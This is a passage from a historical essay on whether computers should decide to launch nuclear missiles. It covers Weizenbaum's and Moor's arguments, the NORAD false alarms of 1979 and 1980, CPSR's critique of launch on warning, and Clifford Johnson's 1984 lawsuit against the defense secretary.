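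McCarthy also saw a threat in Weizenbaum's remark that self-knowledge spares people from having to ask how they should act. He thought a priesthood would be needed to interpret such a rule in particular cases, and would form. Weizenbaum was puzzled, since he had meant that people need no experts to guide them on moral questions. He was probably right about his own sentence, but McCarthy's worry is a stronger objection to using disgust as a test. People find different things disgusting, so a profession that adopted this test would need someone to settle disputes.

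Other researchers in artificial intelligence took the book more calmly. Bruce Buchanan of Stanford University had helped build some of the first programs to match human specialists in narrow fields. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Buchanan (1976) wrote that even readers the book did not alarm could benefit from its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria.

### Moor on competence and values

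James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied to Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. For example, many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the authority to do so. A computer that surveys its options, evaluates them and selects one has the ability. People can also give it the power, but Moor warned that they would be handing over control.

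Moor treated how well a computer decides as a question of fact, and in most fields nobody yet knew the answer. He said a long record of right and wrong decisions is enough evidence where standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but the reasons given for each decision matter more where standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays. MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for choosing drugs against bacterial infections, could explain its recommendations, and in an early evaluation experts found 75 percent of them acceptable.

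Moor also thought that Weizenbaum's claim about alien intelligence rested on a confusion between lack of information and lack of competence, because a well-informed outsider may decide better than an insider. A computer that will never have an infection may still be very good at treating one. Moor found the word "bases" unclear too, since it might refer to a computer's internal workings or to the reasons it gives. If it refers to the reasons, a computer might conceivably support its verdicts with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and Weizenbaum had not shown why people would have to reject them.

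This is a strong objection to "always and necessarily". A defender of Weizenbaum can reply that a good judgment requires more than good reasons, because the parties are also entitled to have someone answer for it. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives a recent version of this reply. It accepts that computers need not make morally worse decisions, but argues that people harmed by a moral agent can complain that someone has wronged them, and a computer is not a moral agent.

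Moor considered three general rules for limiting computers' decisions and rejected them all. The first would bar computers from any decision that people want to make themselves. Moor objected that if a computer made much better medical decisions, the lives it saved would outweigh the pleasure of deciding. The second would bar computers from any decision that people make more competently, but Moor answered that it may be worth losing some competence to spare people boring or dangerous work. The third would forbid decisions that people cannot override, which is close to requiring a human in the loop. Moor imagined computers that drove cars much more safely than people did, with accidents rising sharply whenever a passenger took over, and saw a persuasive moral argument for locking the controls in that case.

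The only decisions Moor thought computers should never make were what our basic goals and values are and how to rank them, because we have nothing more basic by which to judge the result. He added that a computer cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, so people must keep asking how competent it is, how anyone has shown this, and why it is better to use a computer than a person. He expected economic incentives and other pressures to discourage such questions. Because computers already made part of the decision whether to launch missiles, he thought it very important that nobody be deceived about their competence.

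### Thompson on tests that cannot be run

If competence is a question of fact, someone has to be able to test it. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh argued that nobody could test it for launch decisions. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, a paper for a conference on artificial intelligence, Thompson (1985) started from how society authorises doctors, judges and pilots, who must go through recognised training and examination before they act unsupervised. He asked what could take the place of that training and examination for a machine built for one purpose.

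Launch on warning cannot be field-tested, because a failure would do too much harm and nobody can create the situation it is meant for. It can be simulated instead, but the people who write a simulation describe the world in the same categories as the specification, so they leave out whatever it left out. People can trust a thermostat because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters to a furnace. In more complex cases, someone can always ask another "But what if...?" NORAD's system was working as specified in 1960 when it mistook the rising moon for an attack. Human beings can take into account something that is normally irrelevant, and Thompson concluded that any complex task with serious effects on people requires at least this kind of general intelligence.

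Unlike Weizenbaum, Thompson assumed that a machine could in principle reproduce every aspect of human intelligence and behaviour. But the general intelligence of such a machine would be very hard to test, because almost by definition a prepared examination cannot measure the ability to cope with the unexpected. Society barely tests people for this ability either. Examiners test would-be judges on their knowledge of the law and assume that, being human, they have a sense of responsibility and a capacity for mercy. Thompson thought the only test of a machine he could trust was whether it could pass as human in ordinary life.

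Moor treated competence as something investigators could eventually establish. Thompson's paper filled a gap in this account by showing that, for some decisions, the investigation would itself be a catastrophe. Thompson also did not think that adding a person would solve the problem. An operator who only pushes a button when a light comes on is not usefully supervising anything, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant suggested to him that engineers were a long way from combining people and computers well under pressure.

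### A warning computer more accurate than any officer

Suppose engineers build a computer that distinguishes attacks from false alarms more accurately than any NORAD officer. Should the president let it launch missiles?

Peacetime experience can measure only a warning computer's false alarms. In the eighteen months that Hart and Goldwater studied, officers held 3,850 Missile Display Conferences, and none of them concerned a real attack. A computer that correctly dismissed every one of those events would have a perfect record, but so would a machine that always reported "no attack". Even a record without false alarms provides little assurance that they are rare. If false alarms arrive independently and at a steady rate, and none occurs in *T* years, the true rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as about 3/*T* a year. Eighteen months without a false alarm are compatible with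 a rate of two a year, and it would take about 3,000 years without one to show that the rate was below one in a thousand years.

Moor would have to refuse to let the computer decide at this stage, because nobody had demonstrated its competence. Thompson would also refuse, and he would not expect better evidence later. He doubted that it was rational to ask any system, human or mechanical, to identify an attack and launch missiles within eight minutes.

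Even if someone could prove the computer's accuracy, Wiener would still want to know what goal its makers had given it and whether anyone could follow its work in time to stop it. McCarthy did not discuss this case in the exchange over the book, but his reasoning about psychotherapy suggests he would have said that launching on warning, if wrong, is wrong for officers and computers alike, and otherwise should be left to whichever is more accurate.

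Moor would probably let the computer identify attacks. His principle would also allow it to launch, provided that people had first decided what retaliation was for and how many innocent lives it was worth. A president could write down those priorities in peacetime and leave the rest to the machine, with nobody able to override it if overrides made mistakes more likely. Few opponents of automated launch would accept this result.

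Weizenbaum could accept that a computer had correctly detected an attack and still refuse to let it decide whether to retaliate. Calculation can establish that missiles are on their way, but someone must still choose whether to kill millions of people in return. The American missiles would not save the cities under attack, so even a president with perfect information might decide that there was no longer any point in firing them.

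This answer is persuasive as long as the president has time to choose. Under launch on warning, the president would have only minutes and no independent source of information. The more accurate the computer was, the less reason the president would have to overrule it, and the president would end up in the same position as Thompson's operator with a button and a light. Weizenbaum's principle therefore requires a human in the loop who has enough time to make a real choice, which counts against launch on warning even when a person gives the order.

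If keeping people in the loop, as the principle requires, made an accidental war ten times as likely, it would be hard to justify the additional deaths by appealing to human responsibility. In that situation Moor's concern with consequences seems the better guide. But governments could also ride out an attack before responding, which would avoid both an automatic launch and a president having to decide within minutes.

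### "It cannot go on without us"

By the mid-1980s Weizenbaum was asking his colleagues to withhold their work. His appeal appeared in CPSR's bulletin in November 1986, and Computers and People (1987), the renamed magazine that Berkeley still edited, reprinted it as "Nuclear Weapons - And the Simplest Truths". On visits to West Germany, where he also took part in computer scientists' peace campaigns, Weizenbaum had been struck by the holes in the streets meant for nuclear land mines and by how normal daily life seemed around them. He argued that nobody could develop the weapons then threatening the world without the willing help of computer professionals, writing, "It cannot go on without us!" He added that those who gave that help had little right to blame politicians for failing to bring peace.

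Weizenbaum thought that the language researchers used to describe their work kept them from seeing its purpose. A doctoral student had described a project in which a child tells a computer that a cartoon bear should say thank you, and that a kitten should give the bear its ball. Weizenbaum restated this as a fighter pilot telling a computer to destroy any tanks it sees and not to bother him about it. The Pentagon was then planning a "pilot's associate" of this kind. He also thought that describing computers as systems that understand, see, decide and judge made researchers less able to evaluate their own work and to recognise what others would use it for.

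Many scientists argued that a computer is only a tool and that they could not know how others would use it. Weizenbaum replied that they knew, with virtual certainty, that the military would use every result it could. He thought researchers therefore had to ask how their work would finally be used, and decide whether they would be willing to do the same thing with their own hands. He was not a pacifist, and accepted that a state needs armed forces as a city needs a fire department. But he added that no city wants a fire station on every corner, or a fire department that commits arson in neighbouring villages as a precaution.

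Weizenbaum answered the excuse that somebody else would do the work by saying that a thief could say the same about robbing a sleeping drunk. This comparison, like Berkeley's locksmith example, rebuts the simple excuse but does not address Martin Moore's worry about second-rate engineers. Weizenbaum hoped to encourage those who already agreed with him and to bring the subject into public debate. He did not expect a general strike, and he counted even modest success as an effect.

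The appeal was much broader than the book's argument. It covered research on speech, vision and much else, most with civilian uses, and left each person to decide where to stop. A rule against letting computers launch missiles would have been far easier to state and check. Finnemore and Sikkink's review of successful norms suggests such a rule would also have been more likely to spread.

In an editorial in the same issue of the magazine as the appeal, Berkeley argued that programmers could in time program wisdom, observing that computers already played chess better than 95 percent of chess club members. Anyone who accepted his argument could still refuse to build weapons, but would have no reason to accept Weizenbaum's view that tasks demanding wisdom should be left to people.

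### Where the values enter

Later readers have disagreed about how well Weizenbaum's case has held up. Sarasin (2022) found the book sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson's reassessment of Moor's reply, published in *Minds and Machines*, is more damaging to the compromise that Moor proposed. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) disputes several of his arguments, including his conclusion that computers should never choose human values and goals. She argues that people cannot keep to this rule because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make.

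A warning computer is a good example in support of her view. Its programmers have to set the probability of attack at which it will launch. Let *F* be the harm of launching at a false alarm and *M* the harm of failing to launch during a real attack. To minimize expected harm, the computer should launch when the probability of attack exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). No measurement can supply the ratio of *F* to *M*, which depends on how much the lives of people in another country count against the value of retaliating. Moor would want people to set this ratio, and they could, but in practice it might be a number in a program that the president has never seen. If people judged a mistaken launch to be 99 times as bad as a missed retaliation, the computer would launch at any probability above 99 percent, so it would have launched at the false alarm over the rising moon, which came with 99.9 percent certainty.

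## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and launch on warning

CPSR published Weizenbaum's 1986 appeal in its bulletin, but its aim was narrower than his. Severo Ornstein and others on the 1981 mailing list at Xerox PARC were worried about nuclear war, and soon met regularly with Stanford researchers, graduate students, people from the computer industry and local activists. They asked what computer professionals in particular could contribute to nuclear disarmament. One answer was to examine the computers that would warn of an attack, and the policy of launching missiles in response to their warnings.

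### The physicians' example

The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Finn and DuPont recount that early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office and started a newsletter. Its first president was Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at PARC. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist also at PARC, and John Larson directed the Palo Alto chapter, which set the national agenda in the early years.

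CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, an organisation of doctors against nuclear war that dated from the 1960s. The doctors had taken a moral position while still speaking as professionals. They could describe what a bomb would do to a city's people without claiming to be strategists, and computer professionals could likewise describe how large programs fail. Doctors were also an audience for computer professionals. CPSR's chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote a paper on computer unreliability for a 1983 symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war, and Neumann (1985) later offered it to readers of *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Alan Borning presented part of his work on the subject at an international congress of physicians.

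CPSR also followed the doctors in setting up local chapters. Ornstein came to think this was a mistake, because computer people are unevenly spread across the country and he did not expect small chapters to last. Even so, at its peak in 1988–89 the organisation had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

When CPSR registered, it published guidelines on what a non-profit organisation of its kind could do. Its main work had to be education. It could publish, lecture and talk to reporters, but it could not introduce specific legislation or lobby for it. McCracken, by contrast, had counted senators in 1969 before the vote on the ABM system.

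### Moral talk and technical statements

Members disagreed about which arguments to make. In August 1982 several of them discussed what made the physicians effective, and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends. Suchman often led conversations on whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially ones that explained the limits of computers.

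At local meetings, CPSR members studied the arms race and discussed the morality of weapons designed for global war. In public, they mostly limited themselves to the role of computers in nuclear weapons systems. An early newspaper advertisement stated that computer failure, human error, or both could start a nuclear war by accident. But CPSR's general statement also deplored the use of its members' skills for weapons that added less to security than to "our common peril", a judgement as much moral and strategic as technical.

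Technical arguments let CPSR answer William Harrison's 1969 complaint that computing gives nobody any standing on foreign policy. They also suited an educational charity, and people who disagreed about almost everything else in politics could endorse them. Finn and DuPont think that CPSR stood out from other anti-nuclear groups because it questioned whether the machines were reliable, and that its members gained credibility by risking jobs and contracts to do so. But members who thought that no machine should launch missiles, however good it was, had to argue in public about error rates, as if a low enough rate would satisfy them.

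Error rates were a promising subject in 1982, however, because the public had recently learned of several false alarms in the American warning system.

### An exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president or the defense secretary aboard. The warning center checked with its radar sites, which had detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The alert lasted about six minutes.

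Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives the same explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) treats this as a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the regular warning display. Investigators tried for four months to reproduce the incident and failed. In a March 1980 letter posted by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, told the Air Force's chief of staff that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. Borning blamed human error, a more definite conclusion than the evidence allows.

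The difference matters for the reliability argument. If a technician picked up the wrong tape, a stricter rule about tapes solves the problem. But if nobody can reproduce a failure, nobody can show that a repair has worked, and the best remedy is to keep tests off the live system altogether. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer and had been refused the money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, records that NORAD built a test centre at another site after the alarm.

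Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, told a famous story about this alarm, but he may have combined events from several nights. He wrote that William Odom, a military aide, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to November 1979. But Odom was also on the line during the night-time alarm of 3 June 1980, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes an earlier call he had in the small hours about a submarine missile off Oregon. On that occasion he wondered how to use the remaining four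 or five minutes.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took the press reports seriously. He wrote to Carter on 14 November that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters. The Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He told his colleagues that false alerts were not rare and that their complacency disturbed him.

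### Zeros that turned into twos

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. But the duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, so about 100 B-52 crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

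Hart and Goldwater traced the false numbers to the way NORAD checked its telephone lines. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. These filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them. When one of its chips failed, some of the zeros randomly became twos, so a line check reading 000 could arrive as a report of 2 or 200 missiles.

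Two omissions made the fault worse. NORAD's messages lacked the check digits that engineers normally add to important data. These are calculated from the rest of the message, so the receiving computer can repeat the calculation and reject a message that has changed on the way. NORAD's officers also had no display of what they were sending, so their own screens were correct while their colleagues elsewhere saw false ones. If the filler message had looked nothing like a warning, the same broken chip would have produced a garbled line check, and the duty officers would have called a repairman.

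The officers doubted the attack because the satellites and radars that reported directly to the command posts showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. By Borning's account, the alert was over in three minutes and 12 seconds. The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But one of its procedures required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, and it went into the air over Hawaii after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening.

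NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration, hoping to catch the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers later changed the filler message, added check digits and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's report with the sensors before alerting the bombers.

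The press gave the 46-cent chip a lot of attention. Contractors concluded that it was to blame, but in July Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark. In his advice on answering reporters, Brown stressed that human safeguards left "no chance" of any irretrievable action. Documents from the National Security Archive show that he privately told Carter he considered the situation "very serious" and warned that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported in 1985 that false events had continued.

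Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war, but their figures on officers' workload were less reassuring. Officers held 1,544 routine conferences in all of 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, a rise from about four a day to about twelve. Conferences on possible threats to North America nearly doubled in frequency, from 78 in a year to 69 in six months. Errors inside the computers and communications equipment mattered most to CPSR's case, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

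The senators also noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether they would have recognised a real attack that began during it. Frequent false alarms can lead operators to disbelieve a real warning. Both CPSR's supporters and its critics could have used this concern.

### The moon and the limits of correctness

Smith used the 1960 alarm over the rising moon to explain what he called the limits of correctness. The equipment had worked as its designers specified, so this kind of error is harder to guard against than a failed chip or a garbled message, which engineers can handle with duplicate chips and check digits.

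Nobody can write instructions that cover the whole world, so designers write them for a simplified model of it. The model behind the 1960 system included missiles but not the moon. A program based on such a model still affects the world, because its alarm reaches officers with weapons. The system can therefore fail if the program doesn't match the model or if the model doesn't match the world.

A mathematician can prove that a program meets its specification, because both are formal texts that can be compared line by line, but not that the specification accurately describes the sky over Greenland. The 1960 program could have been proved to meet its specification and still have raised the false alarm. For this reason, Borning thought "proof of correctness" was a misleading name and suggested "proof of relative consistency".

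People depend on simplified models too, and in 1960 neither the officers nor the programmers had thought of the moon in advance. But a person can notice that something is odd and look for evidence that the model leaves out, as the officers of June 1980 did when they saw that the missile counts made no sense as an attack. A computer will usually carry on without signaling that it has passed the limits of its design. Smith's argument shows that a proof cannot replace someone who is free to doubt the model, though it does not show that people are reliable.

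The four Threat Assessment Conferences of 1979 and 1980 each had a different cause. The moon caused none of them, so an engineer could argue, with some support, that designers solved that problem by adding the moon to the model after it caused trouble once. Repairs seem to have worked against the faults they were meant for, but something else went wrong each time. That is an acceptable way to improve most computer systems, but a warning system has to respond correctly to a surprise that comes during a crisis, because nobody may be able to repair it afterwards.

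### Two arsenals as one system

Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, began his research in a graduate seminar in 1982, and several CPSR members helped him. The ACM, which would not take a position itself, published the resulting article in its monthly journal. He argued that there was considerable doubt whether anyone could make the warning computers reliable enough, and that a system able to help start a nuclear war had to meet a higher standard than any other. He did not try to prove that the computers would fail, and his argument put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to rely on them.

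Borning was struck by how far the effects of one chip had spread in June 1980. Bomber crews, missile crews, submarines and an aircraft in Hawaii had all received some kind of alert. Soviet forces could have observed part of this activity and raised their own readiness, which American sensors would then have reported. Borning therefore treated the two countries' forces as a single, tightly coupled system, in which a disturbance in any part quickly affects the others. He compared this to the summer of 1914, when each power's mobilisation set off the next.

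The Pentagon had seen no rise in Soviet readiness on 3 June. But when reporters asked whether a false alert could start such a chain, Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross said, "I'm going to duck that question." Other officials would not rule it out. Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet false alarms, and Borning could not find out whether there had been any.

He expected the combined system to absorb one error, or perhaps a few, in quiet times, because people would assume that the computer was wrong. They would be less ready to assume this in a crisis. For example, in one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared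 that the combination might set off NATO's war plan, which then called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on an exercise.

The swan incident did not involve a computer, so it is evidence more about people under strain than about machines. It weakens the case for Hart and Goldwater's confidence in the human safeguards, because the same officers who dismiss a strange display in June might believe it during a crisis.

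### Tests that would need a crisis

Warning systems run every day in peacetime, so daily use would soon reveal an error like mistaking the moon for a missile attack. But their most important work would come when both sides were on high alert, and only a real crisis could test how they performed then. As far as the public knew, both sides had never been on high alert at the same time since the systems took their present form.

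Borning collected cases in which backup equipment, the standard answer to such doubts, caused the problem or failed along with everything else. The first space shuttle carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running different software. A correction to an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step, which delayed the launch. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Two devices that each fail once in a thousand uses will fail together once in a million only if nothing can disable both at once. Borning advised scepticism towards very small probabilities calculated on that assumption.

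Borning quoted an estimate that 20 to 50 percent of corrections to a program introduce a new error. New weapons would keep changing what the warning system had to recognise, so its programmers would never finish correcting it.

Much of this applies to any large computer system, and Borning agreed that NORAD could improve a great deal by ordinary means. Some of its equipment dated from the 1960s. During an exercise in 1977, only 38 percent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command network succeeded. The NORAD general in charge of combat operations once picked up a special telephone to the Pentagon to show a visitor how it worked, and heard nothing because he did not know that he had to dial 0 for the operator. Better management could fix failures like these but could not provide experience of a nuclear crisis.

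### The minutes spent checking

Borning conceded that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 or 1980. People had checked the computers, and the procedures had given them enough time to do so. He also did not regard a war started by one isolated computer error as a primary risk. He was more worried about a crisis in which alerts, faulty design and human mistakes combined.

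According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan had less confidence in the safeguards. He pointed out that the false alerts could have coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious dispute with Moscow. He thought officials who blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician avoided asking what was wrong with the design of the command system.

Borning's concession also strengthens his case against launch on warning. The checks took over three minutes in June 1980 and about six in November 1979, roughly the time Brzezinski thought a president would have to decide. If missiles had to leave before the first warhead landed, the checking and the decision would have to fit into the same few minutes. Satellites may detect land-based missiles early enough to leave time for both, but missiles from submarines close to the coast could destroy the command posts first.

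Borning expected that any government that adopted launch on warning would switch it on only in a crisis, because of the danger of a false alarm in peacetime. He saw this restriction as an admission that the warning system was not fully trustworthy. The government would first rely on the system when mistakes were most likely and caution mattered most.

### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin, a physicist and one of the country's best-known defence consultants, thought the risks were manageable. He proposed a system for launching under attack, to be switched on only if American submarines became vulnerable. On warning of a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman III missiles would launch unarmed, and an encrypted command could arm them in flight. The president or a successor would decide only whether such an attack was under way, and the response would then follow a plan made in advance. That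 decision would be based on evidence from several infrared satellites, without waiting for radar or the first explosion.

Garwin also calculated the chance that a missile would fire by accident. It would need a secret code of 20 digits, so a random signal would match the code once in 10²⁰ tries. Suppose that lightning or electrical noise produced 1,000 random signals a minute, or about 5 × 10⁸ a year. The expected number of accidental firings would then be

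5 × 10⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5 × 10⁻¹² a year,

which is about one in 200 billion years. In Garwin's terms, this would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. He thought the true figure would be far smaller, because he expected less than one stray signal a year and planned to require two codes.

Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it most misleading. It covers the chance that noise will imitate an order, but leaves out the chance that people will give a real order because of a false warning. If the yearly chance of such an order is *q*, the total risk is roughly *q* + 5 × 10⁻¹². Even if *q* were as low as one in a million, it would be 200,000 times larger than the part Garwin calculated. Encryption protects a message only between the sender and the receiver, so it would not have corrected the missile counts of June 1980, which were already false when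 NORAD sent them.

Borning also objected that the plan dropped the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, which had long been the main protection against an event that fools one of them. He added that Soviet radars would detect 50 incoming missiles but could not show that they were unarmed, so the Soviet Union might fire back at once.

Garwin's plan made some allowance for false warnings. He wanted the missiles unarmed and few in number because sensors might be wrong, and a flight of about half an hour would give the president time to find out. The decision to launch would have to be quick, but the decision to destroy could come later. This does address the shortage of time on the American side, but it shifts the shortage to Soviet officers, who would have to judge 50 approaching missiles in the same few minutes, with computers that Americans knew little about. For that reason, Borning's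 objection about Soviet radars seems to me the decisive one.

### What officials would say

Garwin described his system in public, but the Reagan administration only hinted that it might launch missiles while under attack. In 1983 it decided to put a new missile, the MX, into existing silos. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that the missiles would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". Vessey added that the Soviets had no assurance that the United States would do so. When senators asked whether the country was moving towards launching under attack, both men declined to answer.

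Other witnesses were more open. General Ellis of the Strategic Air Command testified that the country had the option to launch on warning and must keep it, because the enemy could never be certain it would not be used. Bruce Blair, who had been a launch control officer and then a Pentagon official, told Congress that declared policy was a poor guide to practice. He said the forces were already "operationally geared for launch on warning", since commanders had little confidence they could absorb an attack and then retaliate. He considered the warning system fairly fault-tolerant, but not enough to justify relying on it so heavily.

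Soviet statements were no easier to interpret. Moscow threatened to adopt launch on warning if NATO stationed Pershing II missiles in Europe, but in March 1983 Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov categorically denied that the Soviet Union was adopting the policy. The Pentagon reported that Soviet crews practised launching under tight time limits.

These answers made the policy hard to campaign against, because neither government admitted to having adopted it. But American officials did admit to having the capability, which was enough for a technical critique. Clifford Johnson, a computer professional, took advice from CPSR before suing the defense secretary over launch on warning in 1984.

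### A symptom of fixed missiles

Borning placed launch on warning on a scale of policies that differ in how long a country waits before it retaliates. Governments felt pressure to shorten the wait because they considered missiles and command posts at known, fixed places essential, even as these became easier to hit. Borning thought launch on warning resulted from depending on targets that an enemy could destroy in one strike, and that the solution was to end that dependence. He did not think that better computers would remove the danger, or that a promise not to launch on warning would be enough.

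Blair had proposed the opposite approach, a rule of "no immediate second use", under which nobody could order a nuclear attack until 24 hours after a Soviet strike. Submarines would keep enough weapons safe for that long, but a president, or anyone entitled to act as one, might not be able to contact the submarines. Explosions would wreck command centres, and a warhead detonated high in the atmosphere produces an electrical pulse that can disable computers and telephone lines over a huge area. After a test over the Pacific in 1962, street lights went out 800 miles away in Hawaii.

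Riding out an attack, like launching on warning, depends on equipment that nobody can test in realistic conditions, as Borning stressed. His argument from untestability therefore counts against both policies, but the consequences of failure differ. If communications break down after an attack, the country may be unable to retaliate, and an enemy who expects this may be less afraid to strike. Under launch on warning, a failure in the warning system may lead the country to start a war that nobody intended. Borning's preference for waiting is reasonable if an accidental war is much worse or much more likely than a failure to retaliate. Few people outside the Pentagon would have disputed that in peacetime, but planners who worried most about a Soviet surprise attack weighed the two risks differently.

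Borning could only guess at a third possibility, that forces might go into a "fail-deadly" mode in which they would fire if they heard nothing from their commanders for long enough. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s. Its Perimeter system, as the National Security Archive describes it, would operate if nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Such a system lets a government wait for real explosions, as CPSR's members wanted, but it leaves much of the decision to automatic equipment and a handful of subordinates.

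## The lawsuit asking whether a computer can declare war

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, believed that the United States had handed machines the decision to launch its missiles, and that its constitution forbade this. He was moved to act by the arrival of American cruise missiles in Britain, and on 29 February 1984 he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, representing himself with CPSR's advice and endorsement. The following year he posted the main part of his complaint on Stanford University's electronic bulletin boards under the title "Can a Computer Declare War?", and Neumann reprinted it in RISKS.

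### From a short warning to an unlawful war

Johnson defined launch-on-warning capability as any set of retaliatory procedures that might launch "non-recoverable nuclear missiles" in response to "an electronically generated warning of attacking missiles", before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun with the country presumed responsible. He objected to such procedures only in peacetime.

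Johnson alleged that the president and the president's agents had too few minutes to apply competent judgment, so the procedures were "essentially autonomous" whoever formally gave the order. Because computers make errors, he argued, an autonomous system that depended on them had a substantial probability of starting a nuclear war by accident. He argued that this probability deprived Congress of its constitutional power to declare war and the president of constitutional command of the armed forces. A second count relied on the United Nations Charter, which binds the United States to settle peacetime disputes without endangering peace.

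*‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine for politically radical scientists, had already complained that such a system would leave the launch decision to machines, with at most a yes or no from the president. Johnson turned this complaint into a legal claim that a court could in principle uphold. CPSR could not lobby for legislation, so a lawsuit was one of the few ways it could support a demand for a specific change.

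### Questions that judges leave to politicians

The district court dismissed the suit on 18 July 1984 because it thought the complaint raised a political question. Under this doctrine, federal courts leave some disputes, including constitutional ones, to Congress or the president. Such a dismissal leaves open whether the government acted lawfully. In December 1987, for example, a judge dismissed a suit by 110 Democratic lawmakers who wanted President Reagan to comply with the War Powers Resolution in the Persian Gulf. The judge told them that their real dispute was with their fellow legislators, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported.

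The Supreme Court listed six signs of a political question in *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case about electoral districts, and any one of them is enough. The first is that the Constitution gives the issue to another branch, and the second is that judges have no workable standard for deciding it. The other four cover cases in which a judge would have to make a policy choice first, show disrespect to another branch, disturb a decision that the country has an unusual need to stand by, or embarrass the country by contradicting what other branches have said.

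A judge in New York applied these tests to nuclear weapons 13 days after Johnson lost. In *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1984), British women living within 100 miles of the Greenham Common air base tried to stop the deployment of 96 cruise missiles there. An American living in London and two members of Congress joined them. The judge did not find the first sign, because the plaintiffs had asked whether the deployment was legal, which is for courts to decide, and not whether it was wise.

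They lost on the second sign. They said the missiles made nuclear war more likely, while the government said the missiles deterred it and gave Moscow a reason to negotiate. To choose between these predictions, a court would have needed information from the Pentagon, the CIA and foreign governments, much of it secret. The judge did not think a court could evaluate this information even if it had it.

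Johnson's complaint was open to the same objection because he had made his whole case depend on the probability of an accidental war. He didn't need to, because under the delegation argument an official who gives a power to a machine has given it away even if the machine is flawless. By resting this argument on the reliability argument, Johnson asked the judges to assess NORAD's computers. If he had complained only about delegation, they would have had to settle a smaller question, whether the president would have time to decide, although the government would probably have called that answer secret too.

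### Declaring a policy unlawful without proving it exists

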